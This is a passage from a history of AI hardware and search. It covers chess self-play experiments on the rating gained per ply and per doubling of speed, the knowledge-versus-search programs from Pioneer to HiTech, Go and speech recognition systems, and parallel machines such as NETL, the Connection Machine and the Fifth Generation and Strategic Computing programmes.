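Faster machines were generally stronger, but the table can't show how much of the gain came from speed. From Chess 4.7 to Belle, the rating rose by about 200 points while speed doubled five and a half times, which is 37 points per doubling. From Belle to Deep Thought, it rose by about 350 points in just over two doublings, or 158 points per doubling. The effect of a doubling is unlikely to have quadrupled. The programs differed in other ways, and the dates when Chess 4.7 and Belle passed a threshold are only a rough guide to their strength.

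### Copies of Belle play each other

Thompson removed most of these complications by having Belle play against itself. Both sides used the same program, evaluation function and hardware, and differed only in how many plies they searched. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews the results. In the experiment Thompson published in 1982, the versions searched between three and eight plies, and each pair that differed by one ply played 20 games, for a total of 100. Each extra ply added 246 rating points on average.

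Condon and Thompson published a larger experiment in 1983. Six versions of a chess program, searching from four to nine plies, each played 20 games against every other version, for a total of 300 games. Each extra ply added an average of 217 rating points. The gains seemed to shrink as the search went deeper. They were close to 250 points a ply up to about six plies, but smaller above a rating of roughly 2000.

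Twenty games are too few to measure how the benefit of an extra ply changes with depth. The four-ply version scored 16 out of 20 against the three-ply version, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points. The five-ply version then scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply version, a lead of about 170 rating points. By Heinz's method, the 95 per cent range for that second lead is from 20 to more than 400 rating points. The deeper version kept winning, which is convincing evidence that deeper search helps, but the results can't establish whether the seventh ply was worth less than the fifth. Heinz calculated that a test for diminishing returns needs at least 1,000 games per match.

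To convert points per ply into points per doubling of speed, divide by the number of doublings that one ply costs:

points per doubling = points per ply ÷ log2(cost of a ply)

If searching one ply deeper takes 5.5 times as much computation, each extra ply requires 2.46 doublings of speed. Thompson's 246 rating points per ply then become 100 points per doubling, and the later figure of 217 becomes 88. A factor of five or six would change these results by only about 5 per cent.

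Gillogly's figures for his much weaker program suggest a larger gain. He recalled in 1981 that adding half an hour to its two hours for 50 moves was worth about 80 points. Having a quarter more time is equivalent to running a quarter faster, and at that rate doubling the speed would be worth about 250 points. He expected the benefit to level off a few rating classes higher. A weak program misses simple tactics that one more ply would reveal, so his program probably gained more from added speed than Belle did.

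Even a perfect self-play experiment may overstate how much a program gains against people by searching deeper. Both versions of Belle misjudged the same kinds of position, so the shallower one could seldom exploit a mistake in the deeper one's evaluation. A human opponent could exploit such mistakes, as Levy did by playing long-range plans. Self-play also measures only the gaps between versions, so placing them on the human scale requires finding the rating of at least one version by other means.

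### Fritz and the deeper plies

Several programmers repeated Thompson's experiment in the 1990s with matches of 16 to 80 games. They found gains of about 200 points a ply, with no clear decline in the gain as depth increased. Peter Mysliwietz varied the speed directly by giving his program Zugzwang more processors, and found a gain of 109 points per doubling over nine doublings. These results are close to Belle's, but none of the matches was long enough to reveal a gradual decline.

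Heinz finally ran long enough matches with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, which played 14,650 games against versions of itself that searched one ply deeper.

| Depths compared | Games | Points won by the deeper version | Drawn games | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 plies | 3,000 | 71% | 31% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 3,000 | 73% | 36% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 3,000 | 69% | 40% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 2,500 | 66% | 45% | 118 |
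| 10 and 9 | 1,050 | 66% | 48% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 1,050 | 64% | 51% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 1,050 | 62% | 52% | 84 |

The value of an extra ply roughly halved between the seventh and the twelfth. As depth increased, the deeper version won less and drew more, but did not lose more often. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns for Fritz but weaker evidence for Belle. Fritz searched some lines well beyond its nominal depth and cut others short, so a ply meant different things in the two programs. Still, the decline starts at depths that 1980s machines had already reached, so Condon and Thompson's hint of a decline was likely real.

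### Later measurements of hardware and software

Neil Thompson (not the Thompson who built Belle), Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each examined per second. A tenfold increase in speed was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or about 60 per doubling. Copies of Belle playing each other gained more, 88 to 100 points per doubling, as one would expect if self-play exaggerates the benefit.

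At 242 points for each tenfold increase in speed, a machine a million times as fast would gain about 1,450 points. That would raise a program from 1500, the rating of an average tournament player, to about 2950, above the highest rating any person has achieved. The same increase adds only about eight plies, even with perfect pruning. In chess, a few plies separate a club player from a world champion, so the extra speed matters even though critics were right that exponential growth limits the added depth. Chess is unusually favourable in this respect, partly because a program can score any position with little computation.

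Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 per cent for everything else, including better algorithms. This probably gives hardware too much credit. Computers and programs both improved steadily over those six decades, so a statistical fit to one will pick up much of the effect of the other. Positions per second also depends partly on software, since more efficient code examines more positions on the same machine. The paper's case that speed causes the improvement rests on engineers' own tests and on how much they were willing to spend, and the experiments with Belle support it. This evidence is stronger for the claim that speed helps than for the claim that it accounts for nearly all of the progress.

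Running a modern program on an old computer separates the effects of software and hardware more clearly. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a recent program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100-megahertz personal computer of 1994. Deep Blue needed to search 200 million positions a second to reach that level. If the personal computer spent at least a thousand clock cycles on each position, it could examine at most 100,000 a second, 1/2,000 of Deep Blue's rate. Better software therefore added at least 800 rating points, at 242 points for each tenfold difference in speed.

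Old programs also become much stronger on new computers, so both hardware and software contributed to the improvement. Spending on chess hardware peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and then fell, while the best programs later reached ratings above 3500. Part of that rise came from cheaper computing, but later programmers could also draw on decades of methods that Slate, Thompson and Hsu had to work out for themselves.

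## What chess showed about trading knowledge for speed

Slate, Thompson and Hsu got strong play mainly from fast search. A smaller group of programmers wanted a computer to examine very few positions, chosen with a master's knowledge of the game. If they had succeeded, a small computer could have played strong chess, and raw power would have mattered much less.

### Pioneer, CAPS and PARADISE

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, published a book on the idea in 1970 and then spent more than twenty years on a program called Pioneer. As Reznitsky and Chudakoff describe it, Pioneer grouped the pieces into chains, each linking several pieces to the routes by which they could reach a goal, such as capturing an enemy rook. Botvinnik hoped considering only these routes would make the search deep but extremely narrow.

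Pioneer was invited to the 1977 world computer championship, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki it was never complete enough to play in public under tournament conditions. ChessBase reports that when Thompson visited Moscow in 1982, Botvinnik's team explained the method but could not show him the program or its computer.

Botvinnik's main published result was Pioneer's solution of a famous ending by Richard Réti, in which each side has a king and one pawn. The analysis contained only 28 positions. In *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style*, Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and former world correspondence chess champion, pointed out that the leading programs of the time could have solved the ending in a few seconds with a nine-ply search. Of the 60 problems Botvinnik had set for his future program, his 1984 book included the solution to only this one. In one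 of the 28 positions, Black had illegally moved its king to a square where a pawn could take it. Berliner suspected that the team had given Pioneer just the knowledge each example needed. He was an angry rival, but the lack of published games supports his suspicion.

Berliner had tried the same approach himself. His doctoral program, CAPS, had explicit methods for recognising particular tactical situations and dealing with them. *A Representation and Some Mechanisms for a Problem Solving Chess Program* (1975) summarises these methods. CAPS also reused what it found in one part of the search tree in other parts. Berliner later rated CAPS well above Pioneer but thought it was probably not even a class D player. That would put it below Gillogly's program, which had almost no judgement.

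The most successful of these programs was PARADISE. *Using Plans in Chess* (Wilkins, 1979) reports tests of the program on tactically sharp middle-game positions, many of them from *Win at Chess*, a book of exercises in which the player to move can force a gain. PARADISE had a large set of rules that matched patterns on the board and suggested plans. A plan then directed the search for several moves, so the program did not have to analyse every new position from scratch.

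PARADISE typically searched tens of positions with no depth limit, and it found combinations as deep as 19 plies. Chess 4.7 could examine about 650,000 positions in a three-minute move but search only about six plies in full. If each ply takes 5.5 times as much work as the one before, a full 19-ply search would have taken Chess 4.7 four billion times as long as a six-ply search.

But in most chess positions neither side has a winning combination, and a player has to improve the placing of the pieces or avoid trouble several moves away. PARADISE's rules did not cover openings, endgames or quiet manoeuvring, and applying them to a position took far longer than running a simple evaluation. To turn PARADISE into a complete player, Wilkins would have had to write many more rules without making it too slow to finish a game.

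### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named a weakness of fixed-depth search the horizon effect. A program that is bound to lose a piece may play delaying moves that push the loss beyond the depth of its search, so that the piece looks safe in the final positions it examines. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reproduces an example from Berliner's thesis in which any human player can tell that Black's pawns will trap and capture a white bishop.

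A simplified version shows how the error depends on depth. Suppose Black will take the bishop on the fourth ply, but White can delay this by two plies each time it offers a pawn that Black has to capture. A five-ply search finds the loss of the bishop if White does nothing. If White first offers a pawn, the bishop falls on the sixth ply, which the search does not reach. The program rates the pawn offer as better because it appears to lose only one pawn instead of a bishop, which is worth three. On its next move, it offers another pawn for the same reason.

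| Search depth | Delays needed to hide the loss | Pawns wasted if White has three to offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 plies | 1 | 3 |
| 7 plies | 2 | 2 |
| 9 plies | 3 | 0 |

The nine-ply search gives up nothing because hiding the loss would require giving up as much material as the bishop is worth. However, if Black needs eight plies to take the bishop, one delay is again enough to hide the loss from a nine-ply search, and the program gives away all three pawns. Searching deeper removes the error from short sequences but not from longer ones. Following captures to the end changes the exact depths at which the error occurs but does not eliminate it. Marsland still described it as an unresolved defect in 1992, in a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes.

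Longer sequences matter less often, though, and some apparent limits of search were temporary. In *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Berliner used an endgame position to argue that programs needed a global strategy, because a five-ply search would choose the wrong king move. At the 1989 world computer championship, every program that tried the position solved it by search in three to twenty seconds, without needing to be taught the strategy. The position was easy to search because only the kings and one pawn could move, and a table of stored positions saved most of the work.

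### Berliner's change of view and HiTech

By 1980 there was strong evidence that Berliner had underestimated full-width search. Chaos, one of the last selective programs still competing, tied with Belle for that year's world championship and then lost the play-off convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. A play-off is weak evidence by itself, and the tie suggests that Chaos was not far behind, but the self-play experiments with Belle supported the same conclusion.

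Berliner had spent years trying to replace brute-force search when he gave a 1981 conference paper on it, *An Examination of Brute Force Intelligence*. His next machine, HiTech, used brute force. According to Dr. Dobb's, he developed it at Carnegie Mellon in 1985 with Carl Ebeling and Murray Campbell. It had 64 move-generating chips, one for each square of the board, and examined about 175,000 positions a second.

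HiTech also used much more chess knowledge than Belle. Before each search, a program on an ordinary computer analyzed the current position and selected patterns that were likely to matter, such as particular arrangements of pawns. It loaded them into special circuits, which checked for them in every position the search reached. The main drawback was that patterns chosen at the start could be out of date ten moves into the search.

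These circuits avoided the usual cost of adding knowledge, which is that a slower evaluation leaves time for fewer positions. The knowledge has to improve play by at least:

points needed = points per doubling of speed × log2(slowdown)

If each doubling of speed adds 100 rating points, as it did for Belle, knowledge that halves a program's speed must add 100 points to make up for the loss, and knowledge that slows it tenfold must add 332. HiTech's circuits checked many patterns at once, so even a pattern that added only ten points could be worth including.

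HiTech won the Pennsylvania championship against human players in 1987 and was rated about 2400 by 1988. Belle had passed 2200 in 1983 at almost the same speed. The small difference in speed accounts for perhaps 13 points, and HiTech's patterns are the obvious candidate for most of the remaining gap, although HiTech also benefited from several more years of work on search. Deep Thought then overtook HiTech while examining about four times as many positions. By Belle's figures, that much extra speed is worth roughly 200 points, somewhat more than the difference between Deep Thought's rating and HiTech's.

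Berliner never gave up on selective search. In the 1990s he was working with a student on B\* Hitech, a version of Hitech that chose which lines to follow. It found a 31-ply win that Deep Thought's successor could not find in a single search. A full-width search to that depth would take more than a million billion times as long as a ten-ply search. But Berliner acknowledged that he had fixed a serious bug after learning the solution from Hsu, so this was not a blind test.

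### The equal-performance curve

Newell graphed the trade-off between knowledge and speed, as did Berliner and Ebeling. The horizontal axis shows how much a player searches, and the vertical axis shows how much it knows. An equal-performance curve joins the combinations of search and knowledge that produce the same strength. It slopes downwards because a player with less knowledge must search more to play as well. A player can reach a higher curve, and so play better, by searching more, knowing more or both.

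The next table gives rough positions on the graph, based on three minutes a move and the speeds and ratings given earlier. Simon and his colleagues estimated the figure of about 50,000 patterns for a human master from experiments on how well players remember chess positions.

| Player | Positions searched per move | Knowledge | US rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 29 million | simple evaluation in hardware | 2200 |
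| HiTech | 32 million | patterns selected for each position | about 2400 |
| Deep Thought | 135 million | simpler than HiTech's | 2552 |
| Human grandmaster | about 100 | about 50,000 patterns | about 2500 or more |

HiTech is almost directly above Belle, on a higher curve. Deep Thought and a typical grandmaster are on nearly the same curve but far apart, because Deep Thought searched more than a million times as many positions as the grandmaster. So chess knowledge can replace an enormous amount of computing. But Botvinnik, Berliner and Wilkins could not get that knowledge into a program, while Thompson and Hsu could build faster circuits, so in chess, at least, raw power was the quicker route to a strong machine.

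The graph is only a sketch because nobody has a common unit for rules, patterns and evaluation features. PARADISE can't be plotted as a chess player because it had no rating for complete games. Judged only on its test positions, it would be near the grandmaster, with very little search and a lot of knowledge.

The trade-off between knowledge and speed also changes with search depth. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, revised the graph after experiments with chess, Othello and checkers. They argued that earlier chess results, which seemed to show strength rising steadily with depth, were misleading and reflected peculiarities of chess and its programs. Heinz's later matches with Fritz fit their view. The twelfth ply added only 84 points, or about 34 per doubling of speed if a ply still took 5.5 times as much work. At that depth,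 knowledge that halves a program's speed needs to add only about 34 points, instead of 100, to make up for the lost speed. As computers get faster, knowledge that was once too slow to use can become worthwhile.

### What fast search taught about thought

Many AI researchers doubted that stronger chess machines were progress in AI. Donald Michie, a founder of AI research at Edinburgh, had promoted chess as the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly geneticists use to study heredity. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page, AI researchers lost interest in chess as brute force and competition came to dominate computer chess in the 1970s.

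Michie worried mainly that people could not understand or check the reasoning of such programs. He wanted machines to represent their knowledge in a form that a person could follow and use. A 1978 experiment of Thompson's shows the problem. The grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against a rook defended by a computer, which had worked out the best move in every possible position. Browne could have won in 31 moves with perfect play but did not win within the 50 that the rules allow. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and won on the fiftieth move. The computer's table of moves was complete, but it contained no explanation of the method that he could learn from.

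McCarthy objected that programmers had stopped using chess to learn about intelligence. In 1997 he said it was as if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced very fast flies and a little science. He thought people could divide a position into parts and analyse each separately, whereas chess programs treated it as a whole and made up for this with millions of times as much computation.

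The programmers could reply that their stated goal was to win games, and that competition made it hard to overstate a program's strength. Berliner illustrated this with an embarrassing episode of his own from about 1969. He wanted his program J. Biit to beat MacHack VI, the best program of the day, which always played the same moves if its settings stayed the same. He chose favourable openings and extended J. Biit's stored moves past each blunder until it won a two-game match by 1.5 to 0.5, so the win was no evidence of J. Biit's general strength. A tournament against unfamiliar opponents is much harder to rig, and it tests the whole game instead of a few chosen positions.

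In the *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, Jonathan Schaeffer counted the power of brute-force search among chess's important lessons for AI. Frey had gone further in the 1980s, concluding that AI researchers should adopt the methods of computer chess. These replies address the charge that the work was unscientific, but not Michie's complaint, because winning more games does not make a machine's choices easier to understand. They also don't show whether the lesson applied beyond chess.

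### Go

Search had no comparable success in Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The best Go programs of the 1980s still lost easily to ordinary club players. The usual explanation is that Go has more possible moves, about 250 in a typical position compared with 35 in chess. By the formula for perfect pruning, a six-ply search in Go would have to score at least 31 million final positions. Belle could examine 29 million positions in three minutes, so a Go machine of the same speed would search almost six plies in that time, compared with Belle's eight in chess.

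Two plies are too few to explain such a large difference in strength. The greater difficulty was scoring the final positions. A chess program can get a useful score almost at once by counting the pieces. In Go, the value of a group of stones depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may take dozens of moves to settle. Without a quick and reasonably accurate score, searching more positions only gives a program more bad estimates to compare.

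But knowledge had not produced a strong Go program either. Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox spent much of the 1970s on a program with explicit representations of groups, connections and territory, and it too played far worse than a good amateur. Wilkins argued at the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* that Go had become a better subject than chess for AI research. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks that had learned to suggest moves and score positions. Developing it took a great deal of computing power, but a faster version of Belle's method would not have been enough.

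### Harpy and Hearsay-II

Speech recognition was a better case for search outside games. In 1971 the American defence research agency ARPA began a five-year project to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10 per cent. Carnegie Mellon built two of them, Harpy and Hearsay-II. *Hearsay-II* (Erman and Lesser, 1978) reports a successful demonstration of the second system in September 1976.

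Hearsay-II divided its knowledge among separate programs for units such as syllables, words and phrases. The programs communicated through a shared store called a blackboard. One program might post a guess that a certain word began half a second into the sentence, and another might use that guess to predict the next word. A scheduler chose which guess to pursue. Later designers of expert systems borrowed this organisation.

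Harpy worked much more simply. Before anyone spoke to it, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of the words and how neighbouring words run together into a single network of about 15,000 states. Every permitted sentence was a path through this network. *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, explains that Harpy followed only a few of the best paths in parallel. It dropped the rest and never went back to them.

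| | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences misunderstood | 5% | about 9% |
| Instructions for each second of speech | 28 million | 60 to 85 million |
| Test sentences | 184, from five speakers | just over 20, from one speaker |

Harpy's advantage over Hearsay-II in accuracy is less certain than it looks. Hearsay-II misunderstood only two of its test sentences, so its true error rate could have been anywhere from 1 to nearly 30 per cent. The difference in computing time is clearer. A computer running a million instructions a second would have needed 28 seconds to process each second of speech with Harpy, and between 60 and 85 with Hearsay-II.

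Harpy's success supports simple, uniform search, but the system also relied on knowledge. Its designers put a lot of knowledge about language into the network and combined it in advance. They gave up flexibility, since Harpy could recognise only sentences in its network, and any change to the grammar meant rebuilding it. Unlike Belle, Harpy saved computing time by using more storage. It already took up nearly all the memory a PDP-10 could address, so a much larger vocabulary would have needed a bigger machine even if users were willing to wait.

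## Parallel computers built for artificial intelligence

Harpy nearly filled a PDP-10's memory, but adding memory to an ordinary computer does not make it faster, because its single processor still accesses memory one word at a time. A KA PDP-10 needs about a quarter of a second to access all 262,144 of its words once. With ten times the memory, it would need two and a half seconds, and an even smaller share of the machine would be doing useful work at any moment. In a brain, cells everywhere can be active at once. Good had wanted an "ultraparallel" machine partly for this reason. By the late 1970s, integrated circuits were cheap enough for researchers to design massively parallel computers, with thousands of processors or more working at the same time.

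Thousands of processors working together must be able to exchange data. In his 1976 essay, Moravec proposed doing this with a network that sorts messages, based on a design by K. E. Batcher. Each message carries a priority and the number of its destination processor. All the processors send at once, and the network sorts the messages by destination, delivers the most urgent one to each processor and tells every sender whether its message got through. Moravec calculated that the network would need 2.4 sorting chips per processor for a machine with 128 processors, about four for 1,024 and nearly 13 for a million. A message would cross the 1,024-processor network in two microseconds, the time a KA took to execute two instructions. However, each processor could receive only one message every 0.7 microseconds. If all the others requested the same fact from one processor, the last would wait about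 0.7 milliseconds, a thousand times as long as the first.

Moravec also sketched a version of Lisp in which a processor hands each part of a calculation to another free processor, so that a tree search spreads across the machine automatically. He called these outlines "only partly baked" and thought that people would find the faults only by building and using a moderate-sized machine.

### NETL and its markers

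Scott Fahlman of MIT designed NETL, a machine with much simpler parts. It stores knowledge as a semantic network, in which each node stands for a concept, such as "apple" or "red", and each link for a relation between concepts. Every node and link is a small piece of hardware. A node can hold about 16 markers, each a single bit, and a link can copy a marker from one node to another. An ordinary computer issues the commands, and all the nodes and links concerned carry out each one at the same time.

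Suppose someone asks which fruits are red, and the network contains 10,000 kinds of fruit on six levels, with "fruit" at the top and particular varieties at the bottom. The search would go like this:

1. The computer places marker 1 on "fruit".
2. It tells every "kind of" link to copy marker 1 downwards. The first command takes the marker to apples and pears, and after five commands every fruit has it.
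3. It places marker 2 on "red" and tells every colour link to copy that marker to the things of that colour.
4. It tells every node that holds both markers to set marker 3.

This takes nine commands. A serial program that looked up the colour of each of the 10,000 fruits in turn would take about a second on a KA if each lookup needed 100 instructions. With 100,000 fruits on the same six levels, the serial program would need ten seconds, while NETL would still need nine commands. NETL's time depends on the network's depth and hardly at all on how much the network contains. NETL has to read out the answers one by one, so it saves the most time when few nodes end up with both markers.

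In *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge*, Fahlman tested NETL on a Lisp simulator, so his timings were simulated too. A year after his 1979 book on NETL, he estimated in *Design Sketch for a Million-Element NETL Machine* (1980) that a million nodes and links would need about 7,000 chips, 4,000 of them ordinary memory chips. That is about 140 elements per chip, whereas Moravec's network for a million processors needed nearly 13 chips per processor, not counting the processor itself.

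NETL's elements are so cheap because a marker carries almost no information. It doesn't even show which node it started from. Suppose someone wants to find the people who work in the town where they were born. The computer can mark everybody, send the marker along the "born in" links to the towns, and then send it back along the "works in" links. But this marks everybody who works in a town where somebody was born, which is a much larger group. To find the right people with markers, the computer would need a separate marker for each person or would have to take people a few at a time.

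Exceptions cause another difficulty. Suppose the network records that elephants are grey, that royal elephants are not, and that Clyde is a royal elephant. If someone also links Clyde directly to "elephant", the markers for "grey" and "not grey" reach Clyde after the same number of steps, so the program has no sound way to choose between them by when they arrive. Designers controlled the markers with heuristics, which could give wrong answers in complicated networks.

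### The Connection Machine

Both criticisms of markers come from *The Connection Machine* (Hillis 1981), a memo that Daniel Hillis wrote as a graduate student at MIT. He credited Fahlman's thesis with starting him on the problem. Hillis complained that programs "become slow as they become smart". AI programs of the time used a few hundred facts and took minutes to make decisions that people needed in seconds. He wanted programs with a few million facts and thought that an ordinary computer would take years to run them.

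His estimate of years is longer than proportional growth would give. Going from a few hundred facts to a few million is a ten-thousandfold increase, which would turn three minutes into three weeks. The time would reach years only if it grew faster than the number of facts, as it does when a program tries facts in combination. In that case, a machine with one processor per fact would also slow down as facts were added.

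Hillis had a better argument against relying on faster single processors. Even at the speed of light, a signal needs about a nanosecond to cross a computer six inches on a side. He estimated that a machine that took one step per nanosecond would be less than a hundred times as fast as those already available. Most of the chips in an ordinary computer were memory, and nearly all of that memory sat idle at any moment. He therefore proposed putting a small processor next to each piece of data.

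Each cell in his design held about 150 bits, a simple processor and a device for passing messages. It was wired only to nearby cells. To reach a distant cell, it sent a message addressed by direction and distance, such as up two and over five. The next cell passed the message up and changed the address to up one and over five, and so on until both numbers were zero. This let the cells behave as if they were wired in the same pattern as the concepts they represented.

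Messages could carry addresses as well as markers, which removed NETL's worst limitation. The hardware for each person could store two addresses, one for the town where the person was born and one for the town where the person worked. A single command to compare them would then answer the earlier question for everybody at once.

Each cell in Hillis's design had only three connections, but a concept may have thousands of links, so he represented each concept by a tree of cells. A concept with 1,000 links used 999 cells on about ten levels. Each fact used one cell for the link and added roughly one cell to each of three trees, for the two concepts and the relation between them. At four cells per fact, the million-cell machine he had in mind would have held about 250,000 facts, roughly a tenth of what he wanted.

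### From the memo to the CM-1

Hillis planned a prototype with 131,072 cells. DARPA, the defence research agency formerly called ARPA, paid for the early work, and in 1983 Hillis and Cheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines Corporation to build and sell the computer. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, reports that the agency agreed in 1984 to pay $3 million for a machine with 16,384 processors, with an option to pay $1.65 million more for one four times as large. The company finished the smaller machine in May 1985, six weeks early, and the full CM-1, with 65,536 processors, by the end of that year.

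Each chip held 16 processors and a router for messages. The CM-1 joined its 4,096 chips in a pattern called a hypercube, so a message could reach any chip in at most 12 steps. Hillis had doubted in 1981 that anyone could wire a million cells this way. Each processor had 4,096 bits of memory, far more than a cell in the memo, and could do the work of several cells in turn. The machine held 268 million bits, 28 times as many as a KA. *An Assessment of the Connection Machine* (1990) points out that two earlier computers, the MPP and the DAP, had already used the machine's basic idea of spreading memory among many processors, and treats the communications network as the main addition.

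Each processor handled only one binary digit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps. An ordinary computer broadcast every instruction, and all the processors carried out the same one. If a program needed one calculation for red things and another for green things, the computer had to broadcast the instructions for each in turn while some of the processors waited.

The CM-1 was well suited to image processing. Moravec's test picture of 256 by 256 pixels had exactly one pixel for each CM-1 processor. Subtracting the local average took a KA at least ten seconds. On the CM-1, all the processors could do this simultaneously, each fetching its neighbours' values and computing its own pixel.

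Hillis told people that he wanted to build a thinking machine so sophisticated "that it could be proud of me", but in his memo he argued only that programs with a great deal of knowledge would need parallel hardware to find the relevant part quickly. He did not say who would collect the few million facts. His argument makes large hardware necessary for one kind of AI, but not sufficient. Six years later, in his Scientific American article *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1987) wrote that the machine's speed might transform several fields, including AI.

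Thinking Machines had sold a dozen CM-1s by the summer of 1987, about half of them to DARPA for its researchers. Some users worked on computer vision. Others simulated fluid flow by following millions of particles, or searched large collections of documents for a phrase. The company also wrote programs for designing chips. Most of these tasks repeat one simple operation on a lot of data, and people already knew how to do them on ordinary computers.

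The best evidence on Hillis's original purpose came later, when Evett (1994), in *PARKA*, described a knowledge system that ran on the CM-2, the next model. The time it took to find every concept with a given set of properties, such as all red fruits, depended on the depth of the network and the number of properties, but not on the number of concepts. Fahlman and Hillis had been right that parallel hardware could keep this kind of retrieval from slowing down as knowledge grew. But such retrieval is a small part of intelligence, and *PARKA* does not show that making it faster improved a program's judgement.

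### DADO and NON-VON

Researchers at Columbia University began work in 1981 on two machines whose processors formed a tree, with one processor at the top connected to two below it, each of those to two more, and so on. DADO2, a prototype that DARPA funded from 1984, was to have 1,023 processors on ten levels, so a message from the top could reach all of them in nine steps.

DADO ran rule-based programs of the kind used in expert systems. Such a program repeatedly compares its rules with the facts it has stored, chooses a rule that applies and carries it out. The comparisons take most of the time, and many processors can share them. NON-VON had smaller processors and was mainly for searching large databases, but its designers also studied rule-based programs. They predicted that it would carry out more than 850 rules a second on hardware costing about as much as a VAX. A VAX carried out one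 to five rules a second when the program was written in Lisp, and at least five when it was written in a more efficient language.

The prediction of 850 came from analysis, not from a working machine of that size, and it covers only how fast a program applies its rules. Running an expert system 200 times faster would not correct a wrong or missing rule. DARPA dropped both projects after the prototype stage because Stephen Squires, who ran its computer architecture programme, saw few useful new ideas in them. He did like NON-VON's way of reading many disks at once, and Thinking Machines used a similar system for the Connection Machine.

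### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Engineers from the country's computer manufacturers worked on it at a central institute called ICOT. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* gives the aim as combining knowledge processing with parallel processing. The project linked the two through logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer looks for a proof. Given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's, the computer can prove that Ann is Carol's grandparent.

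The project measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one application of a rule. Its engineers built sequential machines first, then parallel ones in the second stage. By 1992 they had parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system for them and a parallel logic language called KL1. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading advocate of expert systems, and his colleagues reported a speed of 150 million inferences per second, or about 150,000 per processor. The total was within the range the project had planned.

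Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment in the Fifth Generation project at 54 billion yen, or $417 million. Outside experts admired the engineering. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism, and another evaluator, in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, ranked ICOT's work with the best in the world.

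Users gained much less. ICOT's engineers wrote programs for legal reasoning, proving theorems and analysing genetic data, but according to Feigenbaum and his colleagues, nobody put these demonstrations to regular use. The manufacturers became disenchanted, partly because customers saw no steady supply of useful applications and partly because the project relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. The project met its hardware target but did not produce the knowledge-processing industry that the hardware was meant to serve.

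The combinatorial explosion also limited how much the extra processors could help. ICOT reported speed-ups of several dozen to several hundred times over a single processor. If three rules can apply at each step of a proof, a hundredfold speed-up extends the search by only about four steps.

### Strategic Computing

The American programme was more ambitious and published more exact estimates. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) budgeted about $600 million over five years, including $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. The money was for a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots, a program to help naval commanders plan battles, and the technology these three military systems needed.

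DARPA estimated how fast the computers would have to be. The next table compares its estimates with 40 million instructions a second, its upper figure for the most powerful conventional computer of 1983.

| Task | Instructions a second | Multiple of the fastest computer of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision for the vehicle | 1 trillion | 25,000 |
| Understanding speech with 10,000 words | 20 billion | 500 |
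| Battle planning with 20,000 rules | 10 billion | 250 |
| Understanding written English | 1 billion | 25 |
| Recognising spoken words in a cockpit | 40 million | 1 |

The figure for vision is the most important and the least consistent. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, which is 10 to 100 times lower. DARPA also wrote that a trillion operations a second required a millionfold improvement over affordable machines that ran at just under 100 million, but the actual ratio is about ten thousand.

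An experiment that DARPA described supports the smaller ratio. A university's robot needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved along a corridor. The computer would have to be about 1,300 times as fast to keep up with a person walking at 1.4 metres a second, and 15,000 times as fast to reach the planned top speed of 60 kilometres an hour. The trillion is also close to Moravec's 1976 estimate for human vision before his allowance for skipped work, which was 1.6 million KAs at a million instructions a second each, or 1.6 trillion instructions a second.

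Both calculations assume that the program already works. The corridor program did not have to recognise a ditch, a shadow or a half-hidden landmark in open country. DARPA acknowledged that existing programs recognised objects only in very specific settings and that researchers would have to develop more general techniques. Its schedule called for a machine that could recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain by 1990, so DARPA was setting a date for discovering those techniques as well as for building the hardware.

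DARPA wanted the vehicle's navigation program, an expert system, to apply 7,000 rules a second, at least 70 times as many as existing programs. It was also supposed to contain 6,500 rules, about three times the average. Parallel hardware might supply the speed, but people would still have to write the rules, and DARPA identified getting knowledge from experts and putting it into a usable form as the slowest part of building such systems.

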